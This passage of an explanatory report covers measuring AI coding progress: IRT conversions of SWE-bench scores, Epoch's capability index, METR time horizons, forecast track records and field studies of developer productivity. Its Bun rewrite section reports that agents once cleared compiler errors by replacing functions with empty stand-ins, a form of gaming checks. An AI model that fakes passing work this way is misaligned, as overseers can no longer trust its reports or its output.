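If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. As ability increases, the chance gets closer to 100% but never reaches it, so ability can keep rising at a steady rate while the score flattens. Turning the formula round gives the ability that a score implies:

θ − b = ln(p / (1 − p))

If a model's probability of success is p, its odds of success are p/(1 − p). Going from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, which takes ln(1.5), or 0.41 units of ability. Going from 80% to 90% raises them from 4 to 9, which takes ln(9/4), or 0.81 units. The second 10-point gain therefore requires about twice as much improvement as the first.

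The table converts the main scores on SWE-bench Verified in this way.

| Date | Score | Ability minus difficulty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.2% | −0.70 | |
| About August 2025 | 74.9% | 1.09 | 1.79 in a year |
| February 2026 | 80.9% | 1.44 | 0.35 in six months |
| April 2026 | 93.9% | 2.73 | 1.29 in two months |
| September 2026 | 97.0% | 3.48 | 0.74 in five months |

On this scale, progress was about as fast after August 2025 as before, though it came in bursts. The conversion wrongly treats all 500 tasks as equally hard, and the scores come from different harnesses.

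The model fits the benchmark well. Stanford's AIMS lab applied it to 134 systems' results on SWE-bench Verified. The lab estimated the systems' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from 80% of the 67,000 results, then used the model to predict the rest. Given one success and one failure from the remaining results, the model assigned the success a higher probability 94% of the time. A single ability estimate for each system therefore accounts for much of the pattern in the results, although the wide range of systems makes the prediction easier.

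### Why the estimate gets worse near the top

A test measures a model's ability most precisely when the model has about an even chance of solving each task. With 500 equally hard tasks, the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√(500p(1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks solved. The error is 0.09 log-odds units at a score of 50% and 0.26 at 97%.

Using tasks of many different difficulties helps, but it reduces precision. The forum post *a benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test with a fixed number of questions can measure a narrow range of ability precisely or a wide range roughly, so increasing both range and precision requires more questions.

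Esposito and Zhang (2026) also model contamination in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. In their model, a task becomes less useful as the best systems' ability moves away from its difficulty, and as those systems become more familiar with it. The useful information ends up in the hardest tasks, which only scarce and expensive experts can write. But in SWE-bench Verified, many of the tasks that models kept failing had unfair tests, and tasks that are hard for that reason measure ability poorly.

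Unfair tests can also distort the estimate directly. If OpenAI's audit was right and the highest honest score is 83.6%, the record of 80.9% means solving 96.8% of the fair tasks, and the estimated ability rises from 1.44 units to 3.40. At a score of 50%, the same correction adds only 0.40 units. A mistake about the noise ceiling can therefore dominate a forecast near the top of the range, even though it hardly matters in the middle.

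### Joining many benchmarks into one index

One way to keep measuring progress after a benchmark saturates is to link it to a harder one. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale.

The ECI uses a slightly more flexible formula than the one-parameter model. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark:

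expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

A benchmark's slope describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13.

Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to put the benchmarks on a common scale. For example, if an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 88% on the old one and 50% on the new one, the new one must be about 20 points harder, since ln(0.88/0.12) is 2.0 and 2.0/0.1 is 20. If a later model scores 88% on the new benchmark, it is about 20 points above the first model, a difference the old benchmark could not measure if the later model scored close to 100% on it.

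Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so no model's position depends entirely on benchmarks that were far too easy or too hard for it.

The best models have gained about 14 to 15 points a year on the index since 2024. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, and reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. How large a year's progress looks depends on the benchmark. A gain of 14 points would take a model from 50% to about 75% on WeirdML, but from 50% to about 95% on ARC-AGI.

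A steady gain on the index doesn't prove that ability is growing steadily. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ and argues that the size of the steps on such a scale depends on the statistical model's assumptions. One could stretch the upper part of the scale, change the shape of the curve to match and predict exactly the same scores. The ranking would stay the same, but the rate of progress would look different.

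The index also has no unit that an employer would recognise, so nobody can tell from a score of 180 what work to give the model.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure works like this:

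1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours average two hours. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. A model attempts each task six times, and tests or other automatic checks decide whether it succeeded. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
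3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the point where it crosses 80%.

If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂h − log₂t))

This model adds a slope to the one-parameter model and measures difficulty in doublings of the time a human needs. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025), the average slope β on METR's original tasks is about 0.6. At that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on about 77% of half-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

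The 80% horizon would be about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. GPT-5 is close to this pattern, with horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

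METR's human completion times come from people who were new to the task, as a freelancer would be. Someone who knew the project might finish much sooner. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear instructions, so nearly all are execution tasks.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR finds that horizons grow exponentially with release date, so it reports how long they take to double. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of 228 tasks. The table applies several doubling times to the same starting point, Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, whose horizon METR put at 320 minutes. Five doublings would bring that to about 171 hours, roughly a month of full-time work.

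| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Month-long tasks at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (about 7 months) | 3.6 times | Mid-2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| Since 2024, later estimates | About 4 months | 8 times | July 2027 |
| Since 2024, January estimate | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The dates in the last column are 17 months apart, and the only difference between them is the choice of trend.

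The 89-day figure is the least certain. It is based on the fewest models, and METR gives no margin of error for it, while the 131-day figure has a 95% range of 107 to 161 days. Changing the set of tasks had already moved the post-2023 estimate from 165 days to 131, because older models did worse on the new set and some newer ones did better.

In METR's January figures, time horizons rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in about nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older ones' by less. If the correction cut the Opus 4.5 figure by the full 20% and left the Sonnet figure unchanged, the doubling time would be 4.3 months. Newer accounts, such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),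 give a doubling time of about four months.

The ECI implies a similar doubling time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. The two estimates are only partly independent, because the rule comes from the same models that METR tested.

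### Where the time horizon runs out

METR's tasks are also becoming too easy. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions, so METR relied on estimates for the other 26. Even the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, well below the 16-hour limit, had a 95% range from under 3 hours to over 12.

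Claude Opus 5's results on SWE-bench Verified show that the method gives unstable estimates when a model solves nearly every task. In Vals AI's runs, the model solved about 253 of 261 tasks with an estimated time of 15 minutes to an hour, and about 38 of 42 with an estimated time of one to four hours. A logistic curve through those two groups crosses a 50% success rate at a task length of about 27 hours. If the model had solved 36 of the longer tasks instead of 38, the estimate would be about 9 hours, and if it had solved 40, the estimate would be about 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. A full fit would also use the shortest tasks, but it would still extrapolate to task lengths that the benchmark doesn't contain.

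For some newer models, the calculation doesn't give a meaningful time horizon. METR treats a horizon as meaningful only if longer tasks are clearly harder for most models, and sets the minimum slope at 0.25. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better on SWE-bench Verified's longest tasks than on those under an hour, so its slope would be close to zero or negative.

In November, METR published new results on much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The title states that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, models continued to improve exponentially on some work but were weaker on tasks that called for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A forecast based on automatically checked coding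 tasks could therefore be right about those tasks but wrong about research as a whole.

### SWE-bench scores in minutes

METR has also converted SWE-bench Verified scores into horizons, using the reviewers' time estimates for the tasks. It did this twice with the patches from its maintainer study, counting a success first when a patch passed the automated tests and then when a maintainer would have merged it. METR reports these 50% horizons:

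| Model | Automated tests | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR describes the difference as roughly sevenfold. This is compatible with the gap of 24 or 35 percentage points in the same study, though it sounds much worse. The model passed the tests on 63 of 95 tasks, or 66%. If maintainers accepted 40% of those patches, about the average for all five models, its success rate would fall to 27%. That is a drop of 1.7 units of ability, which at METR's usual slope of 0.6 units per doubling equals 2.8 doublings, or a factor of seven.

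This match suggests that METR calculated the horizons from the maintainers' raw decisions, without adjusting for the human fixes that the maintainers also rejected. With that adjustment, the same calculation gives a factor a little under four. METR also warns that these horizons are less stable than its usual ones, because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of times. A two-minute horizon is shorter than nearly all the tasks used to estimate it.

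The automated horizons are much shorter than those from METR's own tasks. GPT-5 has a horizon of 39 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 214 minutes in METR's January results. One likely reason is that SWE-bench's reviewers imagined an engineer who already knew the code, while METR timed people who were new to it.

### Errors of level and errors of slope

Estimates of a horizon can be wrong by a constant factor (an error of level) or grow at the wrong rate (an error of slope). Errors of slope can distort forecasts much more than errors of level.

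If the automated tests always overstate the true horizon by a factor of seven, the true horizon reaches any given length, whether a day's work or a year's, 2.8 doublings (log₂ 7) later than the measured one. That delay is about 8 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 11 months if it doubles every four months, and 20 months if it doubles every seven.

If a forecast overestimates how fast the horizon grows, the delay increases with the distance to the target. For example, if the measured horizon doubles every four months but the true one doubles every eight, a target three doublings away is reached a year late, and one ten doublings away more than three years late. If the true horizon stops growing, it never reaches a distant target.

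METR's study could not establish which kind of error the automated tests make. The automated horizon's doubling time was an estimated 9.8 months shorter than that of the maintainers' horizon, but the 95% range runs from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer. METR considers this range too wide to take seriously.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. Plausible errors could make all the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense, because multiplying every human time by the same number scales all the horizons equally and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Errors that grow with task length could change it, for example if METR's more skilled testers tended to take the harder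 tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

METR's comparison of different fields also found similar exponential growth at very different levels, which suggests that errors in a trend's level are common. But Cursor's experiment on answer lookup found an error in the slope, because looking up published fixes raised Claude Opus 4.8's score far more than Claude Opus 4.6's. Memorised answers would also distort the slope if newer models had memorised more of them. Anyone extending a benchmark trend therefore needs to check whether newer models benefit more from looked-up or memorised answers.

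### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described a very fast path to AI systems better than any human. In a comment on tdo's post, Aaron Staley said that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out and about 75% that August. Measured in units of ability, models had made a little under half of the expected progress.

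Models passed 85% the following spring, about six to eight months late. However, OpenAI's audit later implied a noise ceiling below 85%, so a model could have been as good as the scenario expected and still missed the target because of unfair tests.

Another commenter in the same discussion thought GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against AI 2027's fastest curve, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. A rise that large within the year seemed out of the question. No model reached four hours that year, but Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview there in early 2026, only a few months behind the curve. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised some models' horizons, so the true delay may have been longer.

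*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) checked a similar expectation, that 50% horizons could reach eight hours by August 2025 as companies greatly expanded training on tasks with automatic checks. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for this, but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with a doubling every 135 days instead of about 210, but had not jumped.

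A more cautious forecast proved too slow. *Think Fast* measured time horizons for models that must answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the horizon of that model, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This test was also close to saturation, so plausible values range from 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes would exceed the forecast for 2028.

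These cases are too few to judge forecasters in general. The optimistic forecasts for 2025 came true late, but by months rather than years, and the cautious one, based on a long historical average, was out of date almost immediately. Both errors came mainly from misjudging the rate of progress. A forecaster who relies on a long average misses a recent acceleration, while one who extrapolates from only the latest months can mistake a brief speedup for a permanent change.

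### Fast and slow readings of 2026

The strongest evidence that progress has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. As of October 2026, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems' help with research. If a five-point rise in the index still corresponded to one doubling of the horizon, the doubling time for Anthropic's models would have fallen by almost half.

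Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts this acceleration several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule. He thinks that, by simple extrapolation, AI systems might be less than a year from developing their successors without human help. He presents this as one possibility and lists several ways it could fail, including bottlenecks nobody has seen yet.

Outsiders can't check much of the case. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence allowed more than one interpretation. The faster trend also depends on unreleased models. Zvi acknowledges that, with the public models alone, one could argue that the pace stayed the same apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and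 Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the gain to higher spending. OpenAI's internal index is rising by 16.4 points a year, only slightly faster than Epoch AI's public estimate of 14, so the doubling of pace may not extend beyond Anthropic.

Naam argues that progress is slower. He uses data on the research tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI agents in their ordinary work. He calculates that the agents' 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

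Those factors amount to about five doublings, which would delay a forecast by about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Part of the gap is expected, because an expert can be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR timed. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts.

OpenAI's own figures offer some support to both sides. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rises from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rises from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through the two groups gives these rough horizons:

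| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are less reliable because they are far below the task lengths used to calculate them. The October figure does happen to match Naam's.

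The two horizons could grow at different rates because the curve flattened, meaning that a task's length had less influence on whether the agent succeeded. The kind of work seems to matter more, with success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If agents often fail at one kind of work even on short tasks, the overall success rate can stay below 80% at almost any length. As iXBT notes, OpenAI warns that staff may also have given agents different work as the models improved, so the trend doesn't measure the models alone.

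The right horizon to extrapolate depends on how people will use the agents. If someone can easily check each result and discard the failures, a 50% success rate is already useful, and the faster trend is the relevant one. If a failure does serious damage or is hard to notice, the 80% horizon is a better guide, though it still allows one failure in five.

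## What happened to real software work while scores rose

Benchmark scores and time horizons measure what a model can finish on its own. In most software work, people choose the tasks, hand some of the steps to AI and check the result. Researchers studying this kind of work found that AI slowed experienced developers in early 2025. By spring 2026 they were finding gains, but these shrank at each step between writing code and having people use it.

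### METR's randomised trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed issues from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each issue, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 issues and reported how long each one took, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for.

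Issues took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

At about that time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was solving 62% to 70% of SWE-bench Verified. A model can solve most of a benchmark and still slow an expert down, because the expert also pays for its failures. Suppose a task takes the expert T hours without AI, prompting the model and checking its work takes r hours, and the work is usable with probability p. If it isn't usable, the expert starts again, so the expected time with AI is

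r + (1 − p)T

and AI saves time only if r is less than pT. On a two-hour task with p at 40%, prompting and checking must take less than 48 minutes. Someone who knows the code well has a small T, and a project with strict standards makes r larger and p smaller.

The trial's details fit this explanation. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They lost more time on issues they knew well. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and developers complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well help.

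The choice of tasks may also have made AI look worse. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant wrote that they had held back some important or daunting tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. They had also left out large, open-ended work on new code, where they thought AI might have saved more time.

### What the follow-up changed

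METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

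Both of the later intervals include zero, so these results alone don't show that AI saved time. METR thinks the results probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took.

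The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025. METR now thinks AI likely speeds developers up, but calls its new data very weak evidence of how much.

Self-reports don't settle the question. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents estimated that the gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025, but METR's trial, which had different participants, measured a slowdown that spring. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

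METR (2026) also used transcripts to estimate how much time seven of its technical staff saved with Claude Code in January 2026. They finished the tasks they gave it about 1.5 to 13 times as fast, but METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on their productivity gain. If AI speeds up half of someone's work tenfold and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job gets only 1.8 times as fast. People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and such a task may be worth much less than the hours it would have taken by hand.

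### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. During that time, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

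The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He et al. measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, multiplied output by 1.46.

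Even this figure is uncertain, because the developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, but neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller ones. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers also produced more features and bug fixes, not just more routine maintenance. The increase was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. This fits METR's finding that AI was little help to experts working on mature projects.

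The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues call this essentially flat, though it also means that the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became slightly less common as a share of all pull requests. Over the same period, the company's review process changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
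|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. A steady merge rate is weaker evidence of quality when people read less of the code, and a revert happens only after someone notices a fault. The results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't rule out defects that take longer to surface or code that becomes harder to maintain.

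### From commits to releases to users

Merged code still has to reach people. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers in the same year might have been using AI privately. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, such as Claude Code, and agents that work unattended, such as the remote version of Codex. Developers who had adopted all three produced:

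| Measure of output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times (up 180%) |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times (up 30%) |

The researchers also examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, has not risen on any of the four. A larger share of new apps now fails to attract even a modest audience.

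The number of releases is an imperfect measure of how much software developers ship. A team that publishes one version a month could put twice as many features in each and still show no increase. Most of the data also come from public projects, which leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Separate evidence from the app stores indicates that more code has not yet led to more use, though new software that becomes popular can take more than three months to attract users.

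Several kinds of work lie between code and a finished product. Someone has to review each change and make sure it works with everyone else's. Someone also has to decide which changes are worth making and when the program is ready to release. Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

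[θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the stage depends on the one before it. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 is −3. With θ at one half, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

In practice the limit is looser, because developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. The estimate of 0.25 also comes from the shrinking gains the model is meant to explain, so the model shows only that scarce human effort could produce the pattern. Other causes could too, such as AI-written code that isn't good enough to release.

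### What AI developers report about themselves

AI companies say AI plays a much larger role in their own work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

This share doesn't measure the gain in productivity, because much of Claude's code probably replaces code that Anthropic's engineers would have written themselves. If the engineers had written as much as before and Claude had added the rest, the company would have at least five times as much code. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI was credited with about 90% of pull requests by the end, while output per developer only doubled. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' output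 by only 3.6%.

Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude led.

That same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. OpenAI later reported a success rate of 35% for tasks of that length. If the share of successes needing intervention stayed the same, agents finished fewer than 18% of these tasks without help.

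All of these company figures are self-reported. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell the models they describe, and outsiders can't check which tasks they counted.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

The most impressive public example of a large coding task also comes from Anthropic. In December 2025, the company bought Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised the translation of 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026. Rust's compiler, the software that turns source code into a program, rejects many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash.

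Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 then translated 1,448 files. Two other copies reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. After 11 days, every test passed on all platforms, and Sumner merged the new code.

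The task suited AI unusually well. The old program defined what the new one should do, so the agents rarely had to guess what someone wanted. Bun's tests make more than a million individual checks, and because they were written in TypeScript, they worked on the Rust version unchanged. The work also divided neatly into files, and each compiler error or failed test showed the agents what to fix next.

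Sumner spent few hours relative to the amount of code, but his work mattered. He decided that the port was worth doing and should keep Bun's existing design. He also watched for agents that took shortcuts. At one stage, they got rid of compiler errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, and he had to change their instructions.

Even these tests missed some bugs. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (features that the port broke), all since fixed. In one, a line of code both checked a condition and added a file to a list. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which removes the line from the finished program, so Bun no longer added the file and live reloading failed in some projects. The fault didn't appear in the debug version that developers use for testing.

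The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, but he says they would never have done it. The time saved therefore overstates the company's gain, though he reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs.

Shipping the port took longer than writing it. Claude Code started using the Rust version on 17 June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding 563 Rust file names in the Claude Code program. But on 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, other Bun users could get the Rust version only as a test release. Since the merge, the team had completed 11 rounds of AI security review and started continuous automated testing of the code that reads users' files.

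### Which execution tasks have moved to AI

AI now writes much of the code for changes that someone has already specified, especially in newer projects, and does much of the first round of review. The Bun port suggests that the size of a task now matters less than whether the result can be checked easily and reliably. METR's developers did worse with AI on issues of about two hours than Sumner did on a job he measured in engineer-years. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Sumner had a model more than a year newer and only METR's trial had a control group.

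People are still important where the requirements aren't written down. Old code often has rules that only its maintainers know, and passing the tests doesn't show that a change follows them. People also have to decide what work is worth doing, which coding benchmarks don't test. Someone on the Bun team had to decide that a year's worth of memory bugs justified a rewrite, and someone building a new app has to work out what people will use.

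### Why work lags behind scores

Part of the lag comes from comparing different years. The data in He et al. end in April 2026, before Claude Opus 5 was released and solved nearly all of SWE-bench Verified. Neither that study nor the May paper by Demirer et al. provides much evidence about what the newest models do for developers.

The rest of the lag is plausibly organisational. At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, reached 1.5 times its earlier level after three months and doubled after nine. The researchers compare this gradual rise to the period from the 1970s to the 1990s, when computers raised productivity only after companies had reorganised their work and trained people. On this view, today's models could already do much more if companies had enough reviewers, good tests and clear rules about which changes need a human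 to read them.

But the models also improved during those nine months. He and his colleagues tried to separate the effect of new models from the effect of experience, and couldn't. When they pretended a model had been released in August 2025, the fictional release seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

The case that models lack ability starts with the fact that people review code because some of it is wrong. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, and OpenAI's staff still had to step in on most of the longer tasks that succeeded. The difference between old and new repositories is also hard to explain by organisation alone, because it appeared within one company with the same target and tools throughout. The newer repositories use more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the cause, but the models still seem to have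 been less useful in some code than in other code.

The two explanations overlap, since a company needs fewer reviewers if its AI makes fewer mistakes. The company in He and colleagues' study cut human review, and its revert rate didn't rise. Either much of that review had been unnecessary, which supports the organisational explanation, or the damage hasn't shown up yet. Researchers could separate the explanations better by keeping some teams on an older model while they gained experience, and giving comparable teams each new model as it came out. If the first group kept improving, experience and better organisation would explain much of the gain.

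The reason real work lags behind benchmark scores affects how to read a high score. If the lag is mostly organisational, a high score is an early sign of changes that will reach ordinary work once companies adapt, perhaps within a year. If the lag comes mostly from missing ability, work will catch up only when models improve at things the benchmark doesn't test. The evidence so far suggests that organisation matters more for well-tested work in newer code, and ability matters more for old code with unwritten rules. Better organisation and more capable models may both do little to increase the number of people using new apps, since users have limited time to try them.
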